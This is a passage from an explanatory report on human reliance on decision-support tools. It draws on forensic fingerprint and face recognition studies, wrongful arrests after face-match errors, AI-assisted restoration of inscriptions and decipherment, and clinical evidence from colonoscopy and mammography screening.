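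When we multiply the numbers in each row, treating the columns as independent, the ranking depends on whether Ludwig drowned. If he did, the hybrid leads with about 7, ahead of struggle alone with 5 and murder with 2. If he did not, murder leads with 42, followed by struggle with 32 and the hybrid with 16. The ticks hid this difference because they counted in the hybrid's favor either way. With the new table, a historian can see that further work on the cause of death would be more useful than another argument about Ludwig's state of mind.

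The status row matters because historians have only reports of the facts. The ratio of 7 for murder comes from assuming that Ludwig would not have drowned in 70 per cent of murders and 10 per cent of suicides. Suppose the source who denied that Ludwig drowned would have done so 60 per cent of the time if Ludwig had not drowned and 20 per cent of the time if he had. The chance of that denial is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 after a murder and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24 after a suicide, so the ratio drops from 7 to 2. If an equally reliable and independent source reports that he did drown, the two reports cancel out.

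Dates also belong in the table. Pareschi cites fatalistic letters from Ludwig to the composer Richard Wagner as support for suicide, but Wagner died in 1883, so the letters were written at least three years before Ludwig's death.

The tool should list what would count against the hybrid hypothesis next to it. Proof that Ludwig had arranged to leave by boat that evening would undermine the claim of a suicide attempt. Proof that Gudden's injuries came from the recovery of the bodies would undermine the claim of a struggle, and a gunshot wound would undermine both claims. Pareschi's wording could fit all three findings, with the boat counted as resistance and the gunshot as political suppression.

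The evidence for these choices varies. The experiment with British staff and students supports putting hypotheses in rows, as Pareschi already does, and the 50 analysts' figures support software that makes probabilities add up to 100%. Tests of showing evidence on both sides have had mixed results. Merging a disputed fact into one entry and using ratios follow from the rules of probability, but no one has shown that historians judge better with such a table than with ticks, and precise-looking ratios might make guesses seem more reliable than they are. The case for marking sources and listing possible refutations also rests on argument rather than tests.

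So does keeping the parts of a hybrid beside it, though here the arithmetic gives a strong reason to do it. On the undisputed columns and the injuries, the hybrid and struggle alone both score 8, so that evidence gives no reason to add a suicide attempt to the struggle. If Ludwig drowned, the hybrid gains an advantage of 4 to 3. A historian who initially thought struggle alone twice as likely as the hybrid would still prefer struggle alone, by 3 to 2. Someone who saw only the hybrid and its high score could not tell that the struggle accounted for nearly all of that score.

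## Forensic and historical work: examiner studies, wrongful arrests and user trials

A historian who fills in such a table for Ludwig's death will probably never learn which row was right. Forensic examiners are often in the same position, because a conviction does not independently confirm a fingerprint match that helped to produce it. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, point out that experience improves accuracy only if people find out whether their decisions were correct. An examiner who accepts a tool's wrong suggestion and never learns of the mistake has no reason to trust the tool less.

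Laboratories can create some of the missing feedback with blind tests, in which managers slip prepared cases with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes one such test in which fingerprint examiners made no false positive errors and only two false negatives. It also reports that when examiners submitted prints to a computer search, the true source was among the top ten results only 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent expected from the quality of the prints. In real casework, nobody would have noticed these failures, because a search that misses the true source gives a result that looks the same as a search for someone whose prints are not on file.

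### Fingerprint lists in a different order

An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a crime-scene print with those in a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches. In an experiment published in 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues tested whether the ranking affects that decision. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) had already reported the main findings.

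The researchers gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework. When a list included the matching print, the researchers put it in one of four positions, from first to last. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, sometimes even when the true match was further down. The match scores had no such effect.

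This is stronger evidence than most of the vignette experiments, because the participants were working examiners doing what looked like their usual job. They weren't necessarily careless. Most true matches do come first in an AFIS list, so an examiner who spends the most time on the first print is using real information. But when the true source is not in the database, the first print is the most convincing wrong answer. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses had a similar problem when the first one was wrong.

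### Lists of faces

Face recognition software works in much the same way. It converts a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for each face in a database, and scores each comparison for similarity. Police often search with a frame from a surveillance camera and get back a list of candidates, who may all be innocent. Choosing among them is difficult. Stewart and Kukucka cite simulated searches in which professional facial examiners were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, even though they had better images than police usually have.

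In the researchers' own experiment, 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a real suspect with three candidates. Each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" in one task and a short biographical note in another. The researchers assigned the scores and notes at random. All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

| What participants read about the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
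|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

About 74 per cent of participants identified someone in the task with scores, and 57 per cent in the task with notes. A high score made a face look more similar to the suspect's but did not make participants more likely to choose it, whereas a criminal record did. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number, but the two tasks also used different faces, white men in one and Black men in the other. The scores may also have failed to affect choices because even the lowest, 84, sounds like a good match.

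Twenty-two participants identified the man who had been in prison when the crime happened. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that they noticed he had been in prison but missed the dates. Only 21 of the 149 participants did well on a short memory check afterwards, so many were not paying close attention. A police examiner would probably read more carefully, but the detectives in some of the cases below also had evidence that should have ruled out their suspect.

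Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, used longer lists, modelled on the system that Italian police use. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it among 50 candidates. They could view any candidate next to the original photograph. When the right face was missing, people who saw the candidates in a grid wrongly chose someone 28 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who saw four at a time in a column and 40 per cent for those who saw one at a time. The difference between the grid and the one-at-a-time display could be due to chance.

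This result conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's advice to show candidates one at a time. That advice comes from research on eyewitnesses, who must compare each face with a memory and may settle for the closest match. A police reviewer, however, can keep checking the photograph. The experiment by Naser and colleagues falls between these two situations because participants had to memorise the face first. The evidence therefore doesn't strongly favour either layout yet.

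Showing similarity percentages made no significant difference overall. Among people who saw one face at a time, the false identification rate on lists without the right face was 24 per cent with no percentages, 44 per cent with them, and 52 per cent when the researchers also told people to ignore the percentages. Each of these groups had only 20 people, and the wider pattern fell just short of statistical significance. If a larger study found the same pattern, police forces that display a score and tell officers to disregard it would have reason for concern.

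A similarity score may still be better than a decision alone. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), people were equally accurate whether they saw the system's score or only its decision, but those who saw only the decision leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Nobody did as well as the system, which made no errors on these faces. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, novices trusted automation more after using a face recognition system than before. Professionals who use one every day might trust it even more, but the study did not test them.

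### Stricter software and harder mistakes

A police force can also set the software to report only very similar faces. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how this affects the person checking the results. They took pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms would wrongly match, and mixed in some genuine matches. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged 12 pairs without knowing the algorithms' results.

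Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that would pass only at a loose setting, and 21 per cent of those that would also pass at a strict one. The false matches that remain at a strict setting are pairs of people who look alike. Reviewers also recognised only 67 per cent of the genuine matches, so they were not simply accepting every match.

The strict setting is still much safer overall. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, it reports 1,000 wrong matches, and the reviewers' error rates imply that they would accept almost 90. At one in 100,000, it reports ten, and they would accept two or three. These are rough upper estimates because the researchers chose the most similar pairs at each level. But when the strict setting does match someone wrongly, the reviewer is less likely to catch the error.

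The reviewers' false acceptance rate on the hardest pairs also depended on the algorithm, ranging from about 17 per cent for one to about 29 per cent for another, although all four algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency that compares products only on the algorithms' accuracy could buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least able to catch. The rates could be higher in police work, where images are worse and the reviewer usually knows that the software has found a match. Trained examiners would probably do better.

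### Examining the trace first

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls when an examiner sees each piece of information. The examiner studies the trace, such as a smudged fingerprint, and records its features before seeing the suspect's print and reaching a conclusion. An expanded version by Dror and Kukucka covers other kinds of decision and keeps irrelevant information, such as a suspect's criminal record, away from the examiner. A search tool can hide its scores and ranking until the examiner has recorded a conclusion. The examiner can change the conclusion afterwards, but the change stays on file.

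Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* why the order of examination matters. A suspect's print is usually much clearer than the mark from the crime scene, and examiners tend to work backwards from the print to the mark. They may then see features in the blurred mark that aren't there.

There is good evidence that irrelevant information affects forensic judgments. In an early study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

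There is less evidence for the remedy. Examiners can't be influenced by a score they haven't seen, but hiding information improves accuracy only if it was doing more harm than good. The police unit that Gibb and Riemen describe already makes examiners analyse the mark before they see the reference print. It is considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list as well, which Gibb and Riemen say needs more research. Shuffling would add work, because AFIS usually puts the true match first, while in a randomly ordered list of 15 an examiner would look at eight prints on average to find it.

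Doctors who answered before seeing an AI's advice did no better than those who saw the advice first. Courts have a separate reason to want examiners to judge the evidence before learning other facts about the case, which is that it prevents the court from counting those facts twice. Suppose the resemblance between two faces multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by 10, and a record of similar crimes multiplies them by 5. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 50. An examiner who knew about the record might let it raise the assessment of the faces from 10 to 50. If the court then hears about the record too, it will multiply by 5 again and reach 250 instead of 50.

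Another problem with database searches is that the software picks out a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so it is no surprise when a witness or detective also sees the resemblance. Changing the order of viewing cannot solve this problem.

### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the city. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed on Dillon's behalf, describes the investigation. The court has not yet decided whether its allegations are true.

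According to the complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen playing the surveillance footage. A sergeant in the county sheriff's office ran images of that quality through face recognition software and reported that Dillon was a "93% match". The sergeant allegedly did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the software had returned, how they had scored, or that the images were poor.

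The number was also easy to misread, because a similarity score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance that two photographs show the same person. One Florida police database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 false matches.

The investigator had several chances to discover the mistake. The restaurant's manager had said the culprit was a regular customer, but Dillon lived at the other end of the state. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. When the investigator telephoned him, Dillon denied everything and described a scar that ran from his hairline to his nose. The complaint says the investigator had all of this information but left it out of the warrant application, so the judge who signed the warrant could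 not consider it.

The judge did read that the manager had picked Dillon out of six photographs. This was much weaker evidence than the independent confirmation it appeared to be. If, for example, a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60 per cent of the time and any particular innocent person 5 per cent of the time, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by 12. But if software chose the innocent person from millions of faces because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 40 per cent of the time, and being picked would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The complaint says that police used a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known American cases of this kind, and that the witness chose the wrongly matched person.

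### Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, CNN) reports that she said she had never been to the state. The error began in neighbouring West Fargo. Police there ran the picture on a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a face recognition service with billions of photographs from the internet, and the software suggested Lipps.

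MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) explains that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the person using the fake card. A fraudster can put anyone's picture on such a card, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured, not the person at the bank.

A Fargo detective did check the result by comparing the surveillance footage with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). This check also relied on resemblance. Her bank records, which her lawyer later obtained, showed purchases in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that police investigated whether she had travelled to North Dakota. West Fargo police had the same match but did not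 charge her because they did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone.

Feedback to the police was slow even after the arrest. Fargo's police chief said the county had no easy way to tell his department when someone wanted on one of its warrants was in custody. Lipps has since sued the city and the detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint accuses police of treating the match as enough for an arrest without corroborating evidence.

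A federal judge in Kentucky addressed that question in November 2026. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge said the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling allows the lawsuit to continue but does not decide it, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

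The police departments in Jacksonville Beach and in Osorio's case already had policies that required a human in the loop and treated a match as only a lead. But according to Dillon's complaint, the Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant. A more useful rule would require officers to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone or bank records, and to give the judge any evidence against the match. According to the complaint, Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a match and a photo lineup.

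### How often it happens

These cases show how a wrong match can lead to an arrest, but not how often it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, and Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in July. Cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Someone wrongly arrested who had no alibi or accepted a plea bargain might never be counted.

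The number of searches is just as uncertain. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that untrained users at seven US government agencies had made nearly 60,000 face recognition searches. Dividing 15 by 60,000 would be meaningless, because most of the known arrests involved local police. Nobody knows how many searches those police forces made or how many produced a wrong name. Nor does anyone know how often detectives caught the mistake, because they have no reason to tell journalists about false leads they quickly drop.

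Experiments with known answers can measure error rates, but some tests of language models in forensic work have lacked known answers. In *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, Farber (2025) gave 30 crime-scene images to ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini and asked ten forensic experts to rate the analyses. The average scores were 7.8 out of 10 for homicide scenes and 7.1 for arson. These ratings measure whether experts approved of the analyses, not whether investigators would solve more cases with them. Experts can approve of faulty analyses, as the cardiac surgeons at first did with some of the language models' reasoning.

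### Restoring ancient inscriptions

Restoring damaged inscriptions is one historical problem for which researchers can easily make a test with known answers. They hide some of the letters in a surviving text and ask a historian or a program to restore them. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* to test Ithaca, a program that restores ancient Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when people wrote them.

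Historians working alone restored 25 per cent of the gaps correctly. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time, and historians who used Ithaca were right 72 per cent of the time. Together, the historians and the program did better than either alone, unlike the radiologists with GPT-4.

Ithaca gave the historians a ranked list, and the right text was among its top 20 suggestions about 78 per cent of the time. In roughly 16 of every 100 gaps, the right text was on the list but not first. The historians scored 10 points higher than Ithaca's first suggestion, so they must often have rejected a wrong first suggestion for something better. They could do this because a restoration has to fit the grammar, the space on the stone and the rest of the sentence, whereas a police reviewer looking at a list of similar faces has no comparable way to rule most of them out.

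The test may be easier than real restoration because researchers choose which letters to hide, whereas weather or builders may have destroyed a whole corner of a stone, including the names that would help date it. Researchers also can't calculate an accuracy rate for text that is actually lost.

Aeneas, a later program for Latin inscriptions, also shows historians parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording or origins. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2025) tested it with 23 historians in *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks*. Historians found the parallels useful as a starting point for research in 90 per cent of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 per cent. Historians using Aeneas were better at restoring texts and identifying an inscription's Roman province than historians or Aeneas alone. The program's own date estimates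 were about 13 years from the ranges historians accept.

The improvement in accuracy matters more than the rise in confidence, because misleading explanations also made medical students more confident. Parallels have an advantage over a written explanation, since a historian can read the other inscription and judge whether the comparison is fair. But they favour common phrases. If 50 tombstones use the same formula and the damaged one used a rare variant, the parallels will all support the wrong restoration. A database might then store that restoration as ordinary text, and a future program could offer it as a parallel for another stone.

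Aeneas can also show that a question is still open. Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus wrote the *Res Gestae*, an account of his achievements. Aeneas gave a range of probabilities with a smaller peak between about 10 and 1 BC and a larger one between about AD 10 and 20, which correspond to the two main theories. Averaging the peaks would have given a date around AD 5, which neither theory supports. Writing a hybrid hypothesis is the same mistake when the evidence shows only that one of two explanations is right.

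Historians who use general-purpose language models on archives face errors that are harder to test for. A model that transcribes a faded letter may replace an unusual surname with a common one, and the sentence will still read well. The historian can catch the error by comparing the transcript with the page, but few would do that for 10,000 letters. Checking a random sample of 200 would at least give an estimate of the error rate.

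### Ciphers, causes and motives

Solutions to old ciphers are much easier to check. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reported in October 2026 that people had used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. The engineer Carter Church decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had helped people crack most of the list since mid-September.

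People can trust many of these solutions without trusting the AI, because a wrong key usually produces nonsense. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, so there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or about 88 bits. English is so repetitive that each letter of a message provides about 3.2 bits towards identifying the key. After 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters, normally only one key gives readable English. If a model finds a key that turns a page of symbols into coherent text, the key is almost certainly right, however the model found it.

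The check is weaker for a very short message, because several keys may give readable text. It can also fail for part of a longer message. Many diplomatic ciphers used a separate number for each important person or place. If the number 412 appears 30 times, a wrong guess will soon produce an absurd sentence, but if it appears once, several names may fit equally well. Codebreakers should mark such guesses so that historians don't mistake them for decoded text.

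Decoding a letter correctly establishes what it says, but not whether it is true. If a general writes that he retreated because his men had no food, he may be telling the truth or protecting himself from blame. He could write the same sentence in either case, so reading it correctly does not help a historian choose between the two explanations. Claims about why Ludwig II died pose the same problem. A wrong cipher key rarely produces a full page of readable text, but a fluent account of Ludwig's motives can fit every document and still be wrong.

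Historians can borrow part of the method used to test Ithaca. Before reading a newly opened set of supply records, a historian could ask the AI what each explanation predicts they will show. If the general was telling the truth, the records should show missed deliveries before the retreat. Full wagons arriving every day would count against his explanation. The AI has to make its predictions before it sees the records, because a language model that has already seen them can easily write an account that fits. Often no such records survive, and the tool should then keep showing both explanations.

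## What happens in clinics that already use AI

Hospitals often find out whether an AI's reading was right from a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's return, so researchers who study working clinics can count mistakes that affected real patients. They can also observe doctors using the tool for months while it errs at its ordinary rate, whereas an experiment might make it err in half of the cases. But researchers cannot control what else changes in a clinic. One that installs an AI system may take on different patients or staff in the same season, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the results.

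### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, which are growths that could turn into cancer. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling, the loss of an expert's unaided ability after working with a tool. Four Polish centres installed an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors performed without AI, both in the three months or so before installation and in the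 three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in only 145. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

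The result with the AI on is hard to explain this way. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so doctors using it should have had a rate well above 28.4 per cent. Their rate was only 25.3 per cent. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the AI made up half of the loss, but the later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas.

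The mix of patients probably did change. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI had a median age three years lower, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was installed. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether the doctors were searching less carefully.

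The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, so the women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, which could explain why the best performers declined the most. It would explain the fall in the overall rate only if the whole group had happened to do unusually well in the autumn of 2021.

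It is also unclear whether the doctors missed anything dangerous. They found advanced adenomas, which are more likely than other adenomas to become cancer, at about the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these were too rare for a firm comparison.

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. To rule out a drift unrelated to AI, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. This argument also counts against a loss of skill caused by AI. A lapse in attention on the days without AI seems more likely, and a clinic might correct that with a reminder instead of retraining.

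### Replies and a Norwegian trial

The journal published several replies in December 2025. In one with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and give their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift harmful only if doctors don't keep up the skills they need when the tool fails. Hospitals should therefore measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

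Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not prove one. They also repeated a warning about earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. If doctors search less carefully on days without AI, comparing those days with AI days will exaggerate what the AI adds. In the Polish data, the AI seems to add 3 points to the detection rate compared with days it was off, but the rates with and without AI were both lower than the rate before installation.

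*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

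| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors differed significantly from their original detection rates, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

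This contradicts the Polish study less than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

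Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Doctors can improve a good deal with three years of practice, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by the AI. A trial could avoid most of these problems by giving AI to a random half of a group of doctors and regularly testing all of them without it.

### Mammograms in Sweden

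The strongest field evidence in favour of AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported mammogram reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The radiologists could also use the AI to help find suspicious areas.

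| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, a difference that chance could explain (the confidence interval is 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did.

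Interim results showed a 44 per cent cut in the number of readings, which follows almost directly from the design and did not require radiologists to read faster. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and get two readings while the rest get one, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45 per cent.

The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent needs careful interpretation. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier could still help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

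The trial does not measure reliance, which would require a record of what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's score. The published results compare two complete systems, which differ in the number of human readers as well as in the use of AI.

Radiologists could rely too much on AI and still find more cancers with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 67 of those 90 and seven of the other ten, for a total of 74. With the AI, they find 76 of the 90 but only four of the other ten, for a total of 80. They find six more cancers overall, but miss cancers in three women that they would have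 found unaided.

The Swedish design may add to this risk, because the AI also decides which women get a second reader. In a Norwegian cohort, the software version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87 per cent of cancers found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of those diagnosed between screenings. Under the Swedish rule, most of the cancers diagnosed between screenings would have gone to a single radiologist who could see a reassuring score.

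A different design keeps the human opinions independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the examination went to a joint review even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This way, the AI can help detect cancers that both radiologists missed, without leading either of them to dismiss one. The design also records the radiologists' judgments without AI, but it doesn't save them time.

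### What an override rate can tell a hospital

Hospitals seldom know what a doctor thought before seeing an AI's advice, but their software can easily record how often doctors override it. A low override rate may mean that the advice is good, but it can just as well mean that nobody is checking it. In the invented example below, two hospitals use the same tool, which gives each hospital 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

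| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that doctors overrode | 40 | 3 |
| Right recommendations that doctors overrode | 10 | 47 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors accepted | 10 | 47 |

Doctors in hospital A catch most of the tool's errors, while those in hospital B overrule it more or less at random. Somebody has to review a sample of the recommendations that doctors accepted to tell the two hospitals apart. In a sample of 200 from each, a reviewer would expect to find about two errors in hospital A and ten in hospital B. Reviewing only the overrides would show that hospital B's doctors often reject good advice, but not how many errors they miss.

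If a tool becomes less accurate but doctors keep accepting its advice at the same rate, they are probably not checking it. A hospital can also test this by asking doctors to judge old cases in which the tool was wrong, although doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

A high override rate is equally ambiguous. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the software before anyone outside the company that made it evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88 per cent of the time. The software also missed two thirds of sepsis cases, which no override rate would include because they triggered no alert.

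### Monitoring how doctors reason

*Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention* (Angioni and Di Bello, 2026) proposes that hospitals monitor how AI affects doctors' reasoning, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. It recommends reviewing cases in which doctors did not override the AI as well as those in which they did, especially if the stakes were high and the advice was fluent or agreed with the doctor's first guess.

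Angioni and Di Bello give the example of a patient with unusual chest pain, indigestion and slight breathlessness. The doctor is considering acid reflux, anxiety and a heart attack, but the AI's answer concentrates on reflux and anxiety. The doctor would still agree that a heart attack is possible, but puts off the electrocardiogram that would help detect one. Angioni and Di Bello call this diagnostic narrowing. They would record it as an adverse event even if the patient turned out to have reflux, because the doctor stopped looking for a dangerous alternative without ruling it out.

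To detect narrowing, the software would sometimes ask for the doctor's own answer before showing the AI's. The doctor would type in a leading diagnosis, a short list of others, a dangerous condition not to miss, or a planned next step. The software would ask in risky cases and in a random sample of routine ones. Doctors could skip the question if they gave a reason, and the question must never delay urgent care.

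The random sample is the most valuable part of the proposal. It would give researchers the first judgments they need from doctors to calculate over-reliance, and these would come from ordinary work instead of vignettes. But a single clinic would collect too few. A clinic with 20,000 consultations a year that sampled 2 per cent of them would collect 400 first judgments. If the AI were wrong in 20 of those cases (5 per cent) and the doctor's first answer were right in 12 of the 20, only those 12 cases could show whether doctors give way to bad advice. Twelve cases are too few to reliably distinguish doctors who give way a quarter of the time from those who do so half the time. Many clinics would have to pool their results, and somebody would have to establish the right diagnosis in each case.

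Deciding what counts as harmful narrowing will also be difficult, because a doctor who drops three diagnoses after reading good advice may have used it correctly. Angioni and Di Bello accept that their definitions and measures still need testing. They also warn that asking the question could change how doctors reason, that doctors may come to answer it out of habit, and that managers could use the records to punish people.

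### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

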